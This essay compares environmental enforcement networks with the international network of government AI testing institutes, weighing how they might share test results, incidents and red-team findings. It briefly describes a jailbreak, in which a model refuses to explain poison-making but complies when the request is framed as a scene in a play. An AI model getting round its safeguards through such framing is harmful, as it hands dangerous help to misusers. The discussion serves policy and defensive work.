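# Sharing frontier AI incidents and test results through an informal network of regulators, and what environmental enforcement networks show

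## What informal regulator networks are, and the two kinds compared here

An informal regulator network is a group of officials from different countries' agencies who cooperate directly, without a treaty that binds their states to do so. Environmental inspectors have worked this way since about 1990, mainly through the worldwide International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement (INECE) and the European Union Network for the Implementation and Enforcement of Environmental Law (IMPEL). They trade advice on how to inspect a plant, train each other's staff and run enforcement projects together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AI institutes network) has linked government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence since November 2024.

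These AI bodies learn things that officials elsewhere would like to know, such as that a certain model is good at breaking into computers or that a certain trick defeats its safeguards. It is unclear whether governments can share this information through an informal network. The environmental networks have more than thirty years of experience with a task that is at least loosely similar.

### Cooperation below the level of the state

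The theory of such networks goes back to the political scientists Keohane and Nye (1974), who objected to treating states as single actors. In *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, they pointed out that parts of different governments often deal directly with each other, without close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. They called this "transgovernmental relations" and argued that personal contacts among officials make it easier, as do conflicts between departments of the same government. For example, an environment ministry that is losing an argument with its own trade ministry may find its best ally in a neighbouring country's environment ministry.

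Thirty years later, Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) put these dealings at the centre of a theory of how the world could govern itself. Slaughter, an international lawyer, defines a network as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. Under this definition, a single phone call doesn't count, and officials must deal with their counterparts, such as inspectors with inspectors or judges with judges.

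In the traditional treaty model, national delegations negotiate a convention over many years, their states sign and ratify it, and a permanent secretariat then presses those states to comply. Each state speaks with one voice, through its head of government or foreign minister. A regulator network has very little of this apparatus. Its members are agencies rather than states, as Slaughter (2003) explains in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*. Most such networks have no founding treaty, only a few agreed objectives or bylaws. Their decisions are not meant to be binding, and it is up to the members to carry them out. Two agencies that want a written agreement on how they will cooperate can sign a memorandum of understanding, which usually has no legal force.

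Informal networks can act quickly because fewer people have to agree. Regulators can carry out a memorandum under powers they already have, so no parliament needs to approve it. Slaughter contrasts the rapid spread of these memoranda with the "lethargic pace" of treaty negotiations. The networks also have expertise because their members are the officials who do the work in their own countries. These officials help devise solutions from the start, so they are better placed to apply them afterwards.

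Flexibility matters most where countries disagree. Slaughter writes that US competition authorities favoured a network over a treaty because they differed so much from other countries on competition policy and had a lot to lose in binding negotiations. Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* describes the same pattern in banking and securities, where national regulators built informal networks in the absence of treaties, although Verdier is sceptical about how much they can achieve. Trust is another argument for networks, and it may matter more than speed when the information is confidential. Slaughter (2004) writes in *Disaggregated Sovereignty* that officials who meet repeatedly have a reputation to keep, and that their wish to keep it makes long-term cooperation possible.

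The best evidence for this comes from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's study of networks among securities, competition and environmental regulators, which Slaughter summarises at length. Raustiala found that networks permit cooperation that would not otherwise happen and help weaker states build working agencies. He also found that rules spread through them, mostly from stronger regulators to weaker ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered foreign officials more than 20 courses, and Raustiala judged that their content followed US practice closely. The courses also served the EPA's interests, because a foreign agency with compatible rules extends the EPA's reach. Trainers can also learn methods from the people they train, and some trainees deliberately keep their own system.

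That is decent evidence that networks spread rules and skills, but much weaker evidence that they reduce the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Slaughter concedes that she cannot systematically support her claims of impact and is generalising from clusters of examples.

A different criticism is that networks let unelected specialists settle political questions out of public view. The legal scholar Sol Picciotto blames the informality and confidentiality of these contacts for what he considers a chronic lack of legitimacy. Slaughter takes the criticism seriously and notes that officials like networks for those same two qualities. The usual remedy is more openness, which is awkward for a network meant to share dangerous test results because some of its work would have to stay secret.

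Slaughter argues that members of a network have only "soft" power over each other, meaning they can inform, persuade and embarrass. Once persuaded, however, an official can use "hard" power at home, meaning the ability to command, as far as domestic law allows. This matters for AI because persuading officials achieves a good deal less if they have no power to command anyone at home.

### INECE and IMPEL

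INECE grew out of a request for technical assistance that Dutch environmental regulators made to their US counterparts in the mid-1980s. The two sides then organised a series of international conferences in the early 1990s. Slaughter dates the network itself to 1997, but the usual date is 1989. That date appears in the Basel Convention's 2012 *Fact Sheet* on the network and in *International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement*, a page by the Environmental Law Institute (ELI), the American research organisation that is now INECE's secretariat.

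Almost anyone with a professional interest can take part in INECE. In 2012 it had more than 4,000 participants in 120 countries, from government agencies, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to the Basel Convention fact sheet. A committee of up to 30 people from different regions agreed on the programme of work. The Dutch and US agencies that founded the network were still key funders 23 years later, with additional money from the World Bank, the European Commission, several governments and others. INECE now offers institutional and individual memberships. According to ELI, current members include the EPA, the United Nations Environment Programme, the Scottish and Chilean environmental regulators, and regional networks in Asia, Australasia and Latin America.

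INECE trains officials in inspection and in measuring their own performance, holds conferences, keeps an online library and brings together specialists such as environmental prosecutors or officials concerned with seaports. A recent discussion series on environmental and social impact assessment drew 161 people from 31 countries. Slaughter sorts networks by function into information networks, which exchange knowledge; enforcement networks, which help members apply their laws; and harmonisation networks, which align rules. INECE is mostly an information network, despite the word "enforcement" in its name.

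IMPEL is smaller and closer to the daily work of inspectors. European environment ministers discussed the idea at an informal meeting in 1991, and the United Kingdom hosted the first meeting in Chester, England, the next year, according to the *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) from the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP). A minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, gives the details. The meeting ran from 3 to 6 November, and its stated purpose was to set up a network of enforcement bodies. The British pollution inspectorate organised it, and the inspectorate's chief inspector chaired it. More than 50 representatives came from the European Commission and the 12 countries then in the European Community.

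Only public authorities that implement or enforce environmental law, or associations of such authorities, may join IMPEL. Each member organisation pays a fee of €5,000. These fees cover about 30 per cent of the budget, and most of the rest comes from the European Union. IMPEL's *members and observers* page lists 57 authorities in 38 countries, including all 27 EU member states and the United Kingdom, which stayed in the network after Brexit. IMPEL has been a legal association under Belgian law since 2008, but it says its informal character remains one of the things members value most.

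Staff from member authorities work together in expert teams on industry and air, waste and its shipment across borders, water and land, nature protection, and methods common to all of these. They write guidance and carry out joint enforcement projects. An authority can also invite colleagues from other countries to review how it works and suggest improvements. IMPEL pays the travel costs of staff who take part in its projects. This joint work makes IMPEL an enforcement network as well as an information network.

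IMPEL is informal, but most of its members apply the same body of EU environmental law and have legal powers over the companies they inspect. The network gives them contacts, methods and some peer pressure, while the companies' obligations come from the law.

### The AI institutes network

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe these three as technical bodies with a clear safety mandate and three main functions: research, standards and cooperation. The British institute initially had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute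 (AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

The network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, the network took its present name, which replaced "safety" with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". The UK government's official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also named the United Kingdom as Network Coordinator, a role that involves helping to shape the members' work on rigorous measurement.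 The announcement says the network aims for a shared scientific understanding and "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring what advanced AI can do. It does not mention incidents, red-team findings or access to models.

The members met again in 2026, in Seoul, alongside another research conference. By then they had completed their first joint guidance on testing, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports, and they planned further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In Slaughter's terms, this is an information network with some ambition to harmonise methods. It fits Keohane and Nye's older definition less well, because ministers have been closely associated with it. A British minister, for example, spoke for it when its name changed. A network that depends on political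 favour can get resources quickly, but politicians can also change its purpose.

The AI network differs most sharply from the environmental networks in its members' legal power. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. They could ask a company to let them test a model, but the company could refuse. The exception was the EU AI Office, a European Commission body that regulates AI under the EU's AI Act and also does much of what an AI institute does. Their 2024 survey placed Canada and Singapore provisionally near the British model, described France's centre as more concerned with innovation, and did not cover Australia, Kenya or South Korea. The AI Office is therefore the only member that clearly can compel companies, and most of the others rely on consent. France has its own institute in the network, but the AI Office also regulates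 AI there.

An institute that works by consent needs a company's goodwill to see its next model, so it has a reason to be discreet about the last one with the public and with foreign colleagues. Araujo and colleagues record a related criticism, that the institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but might affect their impartiality. An environmental inspector can also grow too friendly with a factory manager, but can return to the factory without the manager's consent.

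### What the institutes would share

Four terms recur in discussions of what the AI institutes might share through their network. The first is *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Araujo and colleagues describe these tests as central to the institutes' work, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the main concerns.

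A *red-team finding* is a weakness that testers discover by deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. For example, testers might find that a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, but explains it when the request is written as a scene in a play. This kind of trick is called a jailbreak. The finding is as valuable to anyone who wants the poison as it is to every institute that tests the same model. For this reason, Canada's institute argues, in a contribution to the network's discussions that AISI summarises, for openness about test methods in general but for withholding what testers learn about jailbreaks.

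*Model access* means permission to test a model, and the level of access varies. At the low end, an institute uses the same public version as any customer. At the high end, a company might give the institute a version two weeks before release, with the trained refusals switched off, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Results from these two levels of access are hard to compare, and an institute with the higher level may have promised the company not to disclose what it saw.

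An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, although legal definitions differ. For example, an AI agent in a hospital nearly causes harm if it deletes a day's appointments and a nurse restores them before any patient suffers. Unlike test results, incidents are usually known first to the company or its customer, and an institute may learn of one only if somebody chooses to report it or a law requires them to.

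Environmental inspectors have rough equivalents for most of this. They measure emissions, they have rights of entry, and they hear about spills. But each factory is in one country and under one authority, and nearly every country has factories, so inspectors everywhere have experience to share and reasons to learn from each other. The most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, and people use the same model in all ten members' territories on the same day. Few of the institutes have a leading developer at home. A working jailbreak can also do damage if it reaches the wrong person, unlike a reading from a chimney. In other ways sharing is easier for the AI institutes. There are only ten of them and a few companies, so people can know each other by name, and copying a test from one country to another costs less than sending an inspector. The question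 is whether practices that officials built for thousands of factories and waste shipments, with the force of law behind them, also work for a few AI companies and their models.

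## Choosing members and building trust

An official who passes on sensitive information wants to know who will see it and what they will do with it. European waste inspectors have this concern because their cases cross borders. Suppose a container of scrapped televisions leaves Dublin labelled as second-hand goods, changes ships in Rotterdam and ends up in Lagos. The Irish inspectors know the exporter and the Dutch inspectors can open the container, but neither group can build the case alone.

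IMPEL has run joint projects on such shipments since 2003. The seventh ran from March 2012 to December 2013 and involved thirty countries, counting the four nations of the United Kingdom separately. IMPEL's *TFS Enforcement Actions III* (2014) describes in detail how the officials got to know each other.

### How the waste inspectors came to rely on each other

The project drew on staff close to the shipments. Its contact list includes people from Dublin City Council, the Bremen police and the French gendarmerie, alongside officials from environment ministries. Such staff can compare notes on how exporters disguise waste, and some can act on a tip themselves.

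Each participating country appointed a coordinator who was responsible for the project at home, and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency coordinated the project overall. Without a named coordinator, an inspector in Antwerp who finds a suspicious Swedish container may not know whom to call in Sweden. Naming one also makes it clear who was responsible for answering if a request gets no reply.

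The participants met in Utrecht in June 2012 and again in June 2013 to discuss obstacles in their work. At the second meeting, officials from different countries led five discussion groups, on subjects such as deep-sea ports and sending illegal waste back to its country of origin. The organisers sent the agreed actions to everyone in the project. Between meetings, countries took turns giving online presentations, often about real cases. IMPEL started these partly because inspectors had less and less time together in person.

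IMPEL also paid for inspectors to visit each other. It had planned 16 exchanges and financed 13, which involved 35 officers from 16 countries. Some exchanges responded to problems between two countries. After several illegal shipments from Germany to Romania, German inspectors went to western Romania to see how companies there processed German waste. They visited seven companies and met the authorities twice, and the two sides agreed to work together more closely.

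Other visits were about technique. Belgian inspectors showed colleagues from Northern Ireland the gas detector they use around containers, which sometimes hold toxic gases. The visitors had no such detector and raised the matter with their managers at home. In return, they showed the Belgians a telescopic infra-red camera. Officials plausibly learn to rely on each other through small exchanges like this one, in which each side saw that the other was competent and got something useful.

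Participants also recruited their neighbours, which IMPEL called the "snowball effect". Spain and Bulgaria joined this way. IMPEL also contacted Greece, Hungary, Italy, Slovakia and four other countries, but had less success recruiting them. Hungary and Slovakia had both reported results to the previous project, so a network can also lose countries.

The EU's Waste Shipment Regulation requires member states to cooperate in preventing and detecting illegal shipments, so most of these inspectors were carrying out a legal duty when they helped a foreign colleague. The meetings and visits taught them how to cooperate and with whom. The AI institutes have to rely more on personal trust, because their network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of 2024, is a statement of intent. It includes information sharing only among the things that cooperation "may include", as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute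 International Network* (2024) points out. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank, and Microsoft funded the paper.)

### The 2013 survey of participants

In 2013 IMPEL opened an online survey to everyone in the project, and 27 people from 25 countries answered. Of these, 72 per cent had joined an exchange under this project or its predecessors, 77 per cent wanted to do so again, and 96 per cent wanted the project to continue. A third had no training on waste shipments in their own organisation and relied on IMPEL for it. Most came from small teams, with a median of around six officers working on waste shipments. One respondent from a small country wrote that its few staff found it very difficult to prepare inspection methods and that IMPEL's ready-made ones were very helpful.

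Respondents suggested few improvements, but one was better exchange of sensitive information between countries. Most respondents had a legal duty to cooperate and years of experience with joint projects, yet some still found this exchange inadequate. This should concern the AI institutes, because most of what they can offer each other is sensitive information.

The survey is weak evidence that the methods worked. Everyone who answered was already taking part, so IMPEL did not hear from inspectors who had left or never joined. Usually one person answered for a whole country, and that person had some reason to favour a project that paid for visits and provided training. With 27 respondents, each person accounts for almost four percentage points. IMPEL also did not report how many people answered each question, and some must have skipped the one on exchanges, since no whole number out of 27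 makes 72 per cent.

IMPEL nevertheless cited the answers as evidence that the project was "clearly having a positive impact" on daily inspection work. That claim is too strong without a comparison with other countries or with the same inspectors before they joined. The answers do indicate that participants valued the project and that a sizeable minority depended on it. They cannot show whether an exchange made anyone more willing to share secrets.

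### A small circle or a wide membership

INECE is open to almost any professional, while IMPEL admits only public authorities. The AI institutes network has ten members and needs to decide whether to stay that size.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) sets out the case for adding members. AI can cause harm in any country, and a government outside the network may be the first to see, for example, a new kind of AI-assisted attack on a bank. More members would also bring money, staff and legitimacy, and make conflicting national standards less likely. But new members may have less expertise and weaker cybersecurity, and each additional recipient increases the risk that a working jailbreak leaks. CSIS adds that a large group would be slower and find it harder to agree.

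CSIS suggests that a country should have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity before joining. Some of the founders might have struggled to meet that standard. In 2024, CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up an institute. IMPEL did roughly the opposite of what CSIS suggests, taking in authorities that had no training of their own and training them.

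IMPEL had a particular reason to be generous about membership, however. Waste traffickers look for the least guarded port, so leaving one authority out of the network weakens controls for all the others. AI companies cannot evade testing in the same way, because people in Nairobi use the same model that testers examined in London. An institute with little capacity therefore contributes less to model testing than a weak port authority does to waste control. It can still tell the others a lot about harm, since it hears about incidents in its own country. This suggests sharing incident reports with a wide membership and jailbreaks with a narrow one.

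Adan and colleagues propose something similar, with three kinds of membership:

| Kind of member | Who qualifies | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Countries with an established institute, which should also have strong cybersecurity | Votes and all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just starting | Working groups and some shared resources, but no vote |
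| Observer | Other governments, companies, universities and international organisations | A part in particular projects |

Even the core would not see everything. Adan and colleagues advise against using the network to share companies' technical details or arrange early access to models, and expect each company to keep handling these matters with one or two institutes. Companies want to choose who sees their secrets. They have probably cooperated with the British and American governments because they are located in those countries and feel pressure from them, which the network as a whole can't exert.

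A government in a lower tier has less reason to contribute. In *Safer together*, the policy organisation The Future Society suggests another way to widen the membership while keeping meetings manageable. Groups of countries could form regional institutes, with the European Union's seat as a model. Southeast Asian governments, for instance, could share one seat and one coordinator.

Germany may be the next country to raise the question. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute that will work with international partners. Germany signed the Seoul Statement but so far takes part in the network only through the EU. It would probably pass any test of capacity, but Wählisch notes that the government has not decided what happens when the institute's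 researchers find a serious risk. Foreign partners would want this settled before sending anything confidential, because they need to know which other German agencies would receive it.

### Staff exchanges between unequal institutes

Exchanges look like the easiest of IMPEL's practices to copy. CSIS recommends research exchanges as one of the institutes' first joint activities because they are relatively cheap, and *Safer together* calls personnel exchanges crucial. Neither gives an example of an exchange that has taken place.

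A foreign inspector can watch Belgian officers open a container without the owner's consent, but a visitor to an AI institute may see a model that a company has lent on the understanding that only the institute's own staff will use it. The host would need the company's permission, or would have to limit the visitor to public models.

Public models are good enough for a first exchange. A Kenyan official could spend a month in London learning how to set up a test for an AI agent, and how to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a bug in the test. This is hard to learn from a guidance document. Having few staff is not much of an obstacle. CSIS counted around 20 to 30 staff at established AI institutes in 2024, and the waste inspectorates managed exchanges with far fewer people assigned to the work.

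Funding is more uneven. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American institute's annual budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The country with most of the leading companies therefore has a poorly funded institute, and partners have good reason to rely on the British one. *Safer together* warns against relying on it too heavily, since a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. The waste inspectors who relied on IMPEL for training faced less of this risk, because IMPEL is an association of many countries.

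The EU AI Office is unequal in a different way, because it is the only clear regulator in the group. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests that being both an institute and a regulator may make it harder for the Office to win companies' trust. It could also make other institutes cautious. A British tester who tells a colleague in Brussels about a flaw may be supplying the first evidence in an enforcement case, and the company that lent the model would resent the disclosure.

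### The American position

The United States has done a lot for the network. US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the members' first joint guidance on testing builds on an American document. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US CAISI's parent body, said openly in February 2026 that the country takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also says that US CAISI would keep advocating for US interests.

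A network can work even when its members act partly from national interest. The US EPA, for example, trained foreign officials for years partly because it suited the EPA. But US CAISI's current mandate could discourage sharing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the mandate under the institute's new name. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping secure US dominance of international standards. The list includes coordination with other US agencies but no work with partner institutes abroad. An American official who reads this literally has a reason not to send the EU AI Office a damaging test result about an American model, since the Office could use it to regulate the company.

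It is also unclear whom foreign officials should contact at US CAISI. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, according to ABC News. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the institute more prominence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Either way, foreign colleagues can no longer assume that a confidential message will stay among testers.

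Other US agencies may soon know more about frontier models than US CAISI does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and gave NIST a consultative role. The three lead agencies are not members of the AI institutes network. The contact between counterparts that Slaughter describes breaks down if testers in one country have to deal with an intelligence agency in another.

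The same month, US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A foreign institute therefore can't count on continued access to American models for testing, even if it has good relations with its American colleagues.

### China's absence

China is the largest gap in the membership. Adan and colleagues argue that its absence matters because the country is an important developer of frontier AI and has shown some willingness to work with others on safety. Members can already test Chinese models that anyone can download, as US CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. But without China's cooperation, they are unlikely to see a Chinese model before its release or to hear promptly about an incident inside China.

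The case against full membership for China, which looks decisive for now, is mainly that it would leave the other institutes with less to share among themselves. Much of the information worth sharing concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and governments keep such information from rivals. Some of it, such as techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, could also help a competitor. Companies that voluntarily let the institutes test their models might stop if they thought the results would reach Beijing.

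Adan and colleagues think China could take part without being a full member. It could be an associate, much as British officials invited Chinese representatives to only some of the meetings at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Or the network could give observer status to Chinese organisations such as the Shanghai AI Lab or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that runs its own evaluations of AI models.

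China has since started to build alternatives. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the same Academy launched an initiative calling on organisations worldwide to pool their work on evaluating models. That month, 29 countries also signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Observer status in someone else's network is presumably less attractive to Beijing than it was in 2024, and governments outside the AI institutes network now have an alternative. There are also some signs of movement between China and the United States. AI came up when Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to the subject.

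The waste inspectors dealt with a milder form of this problem. China and Hong Kong were among the main destinations for illegal waste shipments from Europe, and neither belonged to IMPEL. IMPEL therefore worked on links with an Asian enforcement network, mainly for the single task of checking that exported waste reached a proper recovery site. The equivalent for AI would be a channel to Chinese bodies on a single subject, such as warnings about an AI agent that is attacking systems in several countries. Neither side would have to reveal how it tests models, and such a channel seems more realistic than any kind of membership.

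### Signs that trust is failing

A network can fail without anyone leaving it. The most common sign is probably a member that attends meetings but contributes nothing. In the waste project, 24 of the 30 participating countries reported inspections, compared with 29 of 32 in the previous project. IMPEL attributed missing reports to cuts in staff and money for this work. Some of the countries that did not report had still taken part in inspections, because when two countries inspected a border together, only one of them reported it, as Portugal did for its joint checks with Spain. The coordinator should therefore ask a silent member for the reason before deciding whether it needs help with a staff shortage or a conversation about trust.

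When IMPEL asked countries how they had chosen which shipments to inspect, some chose not to disclose it. A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation here, because they completed the rest of the form. Smugglers would also like to know how shipments are selected, so the question is a fair test of whether members trust each other with secrets.

The AI institutes' published work is less informative. For the 2026 meeting in Seoul, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on an open question in testing, and AISI presented a new guide for engineers. AISI's account does not credit Australia, the EU, Japan, Kenya or South Korea with a separate paper, although any of them may have worked hard on the joint guidance. An institute also discloses little sensitive information when it publishes a paper on method. A better measure would be how many members in a given year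 sent the others something they would not have published, and how many got a useful reply.

US CAISI is the hardest member to assess. It stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why, as ABC News reports. If partner institutes still receive those results privately, the network is working better than it appears from outside. If they learned of the change from the news, the institute with the closest ties to the leading companies now attends but contributes little.

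## Deciding which test results and red-team findings to share, and with whom

When the AI institutes network launched in 2024, its members agreed to share research findings, results of domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each member to decide what to share. A year later, they still had no common answer. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the San Diego meeting, lists what to share and what to hold back as an open question.

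The most detailed proposal for sorting such information is *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025). Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, wrote it before the network changed its focus from safety to measurement, and she calls it provisional. She addresses it to the British and American institutes because they are close to the leading companies and usually get information first.

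### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr sees three benefits in sharing. It can build consensus on how to test models and judge risks, which makes developers less likely to move to the country with the weakest requirements. It can build trust, which matters because countries without leading AI companies depend on Britain and the United States to notice dangers that could affect everyone. It can also build capacity, since institutes that see each other's early work don't have to repeat it.

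The main risks are that companies lose confidence in their institute and that information leaks. A company whose secrets circulate among ten governments may tell its own institute less next time. A leak could help a rival state catch up or help a criminal misuse a model. Even leaked test results can help them, because the results can point to lines of research that had looked unpromising. Thurnherr adds some smaller problems. Preparing information for others takes staff time. Institutes that all rely on the same methods may make the same mistakes, so some duplication is useful. An institute that has told everyone its strategy may find that strategy harder to correct.

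If a piece of information seems worth sharing at all, an official then asks two questions about it:

- Is it sensitive or proprietary, meaning that a company owns it and keeps it from competitors?
- If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the whole network by default. A single yes is enough to keep it out of the network for now, although the institute might still give it to one trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case, according to its country's priorities. Thurnherr uses the questions to sort common kinds of information into three tiers:

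| Tier | What belongs in it |
| --- | --- |
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Unfinished research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, results from released models, results from before release if the institute shares them afterwards |
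| "High trust": keep out of the network by default | Results from before release if the institute shares them at that point, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The second question is loose, because almost anything could help a rival. Thurnherr writes that a leak of detailed test methods could help malicious people draw out a model's dangerous abilities. That seems to answer the question with a yes, but Thurnherr still puts these methods in the gray area. So the tiers also depend on how likely and how serious an official judges the harm to be, and two officials could reasonably disagree about that. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and need splitting up. The tiers would also change if the institutes gained the power to compel companies, because the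 institutes would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### Four cases

Suppose an institute runs the hacking test with a hundred flawed programs. The *scoring method* is the rules for what counts as a success. For example, a model might get half a mark for finding a flaw it can't exploit. The institute wrote these rules itself, and a criminal would learn nothing useful from them, so it can share them with every member. If the institute also sends the complete tasks and its techniques for getting the model to perform at its best, the package falls into the gray area, because those techniques might help someone misuse the model.

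Now suppose the model is already on sale and the institute publishes the result that it broke into 40 of the 100 programs. Partners can read the score, so the institute only has to decide whether to share the unpublished details, such as which programs the model broke into and how. Thurnherr puts results from released models in the gray area because a detailed account could damage the institute's relationship with the developer.

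A *result from before release* is more sensitive, even if the score is the same. If the institute got its 40 out of 100 two weeks before the launch, a competitor could learn from it how good the unreleased model is. That makes the result proprietary, so the institute should keep it out of the network. It moves down to the gray area on the day of the launch.

This rule suits the company better than the foreign institutes. The launch removes much of the commercial reason for secrecy, but it is also when attackers get access to the model. An official in Canberra who wants to warn Australian banks would prefer to know two weeks earlier. Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies helps a little, because the institute could privately tell one or two partners that a model with strong hacking skills is coming, but the other members would still find out late.

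The last case is a *detailed red-team finding*, a record of exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards. Thurnherr doesn't list these findings separately, but under the second question the record stays out of the network, because it could help anyone who wants to misuse the model. A shorter version, stating only that the safeguards against one kind of misuse are weak, would probably fall in the gray area. A finding also becomes less dangerous once the developer has repaired the weakness, although other models may still have it.

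### Why a red-team finding is also an aid to misuse

A developer's engineers can't check that they have fixed a failure without enough detail to reproduce it, and an attacker needs the same detail to cause it on purpose. Waste inspectors face this problem mainly when sharing how they choose which shipments to open.

Partner institutes often need less detail than the developer does. To warn hospitals or banks, an institute needs to know which model has the weakness, what kind of harm could follow, how reliably the safeguard fails and whether a fix is coming. It needs the full record only if it wants to check the finding or test other models for the same weakness. The institute that found the weakness can therefore quickly send a short warning to many partners while sharing the full record with very few.

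The short warning also carries some risk, because an attacker who learns that a weakness exists knows it is worth looking for. If the weakness is in a model that anyone can download, waiting for a repair doesn't make the finding safe to share, because the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

### The Canadian case for openness

Canada's institute contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?* to the network's 2026 discussions. The paper, from ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and science, recommends that anyone who tests AI be as transparent as possible by default, with exceptions. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

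An example from ISED shows why these details matter. One model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The difference may be chance, because the first model's score could plausibly fall anywhere between 74 and 89 if it were tested again on a different set of similar questions. A partner institute that received only the two scores could easily take them as proof that the second model is better.

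The Canadian institute calls these exceptions selective disclosure. Evaluators should withhold test material with dangerous content, such as questions about making weapons, and what they learn from attacking a model's safeguards. They should also withhold part of any test set, even a harmless one, because developers may otherwise train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure memory rather than ability.

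Thurnherr's questions don't cover this last reason for secrecy. A set of ordinary arithmetic problems contains no company secrets and would not help a criminal, so an official following them would share it with everyone, even though a leak could ruin it as a test. Institutes that use the framework should also ask whether the information would lose its value if it became public.

How much to withhold depends on the audience. ISED distinguishes the general public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the model's developer, who may need every detail of a weakness. The public should get a description too general for anyone to work out the attack.

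The two approaches differ most clearly on jailbreaks. Canada's institute lists the network's members among those who could receive jailbreak methods over a secure channel, while under Thurnherr's second question, such methods would stay out of the network. The Canadian approach is more useful to institutes without a leading developer at home, which would otherwise hear about many weaknesses late or not at all. But it wrongly treats all ten members as equally safe recipients. For now, it seems wiser to send jailbreak methods to named people at a few institutes that have a particular use for them.

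### What readers lost in the METR redactions

A recent dispute outside the network shows what readers lose through selective disclosure. In autumn 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It also reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

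In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

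The public therefore got the conclusion without the best evidence for it. That matters because METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. At 1.3, Anthropic would be moving somewhat faster than before, while at 3 it would be making three years of its earlier progress every year. A government would plan differently for the two, and outside experts can't narrow the range with evidence they haven't seen.

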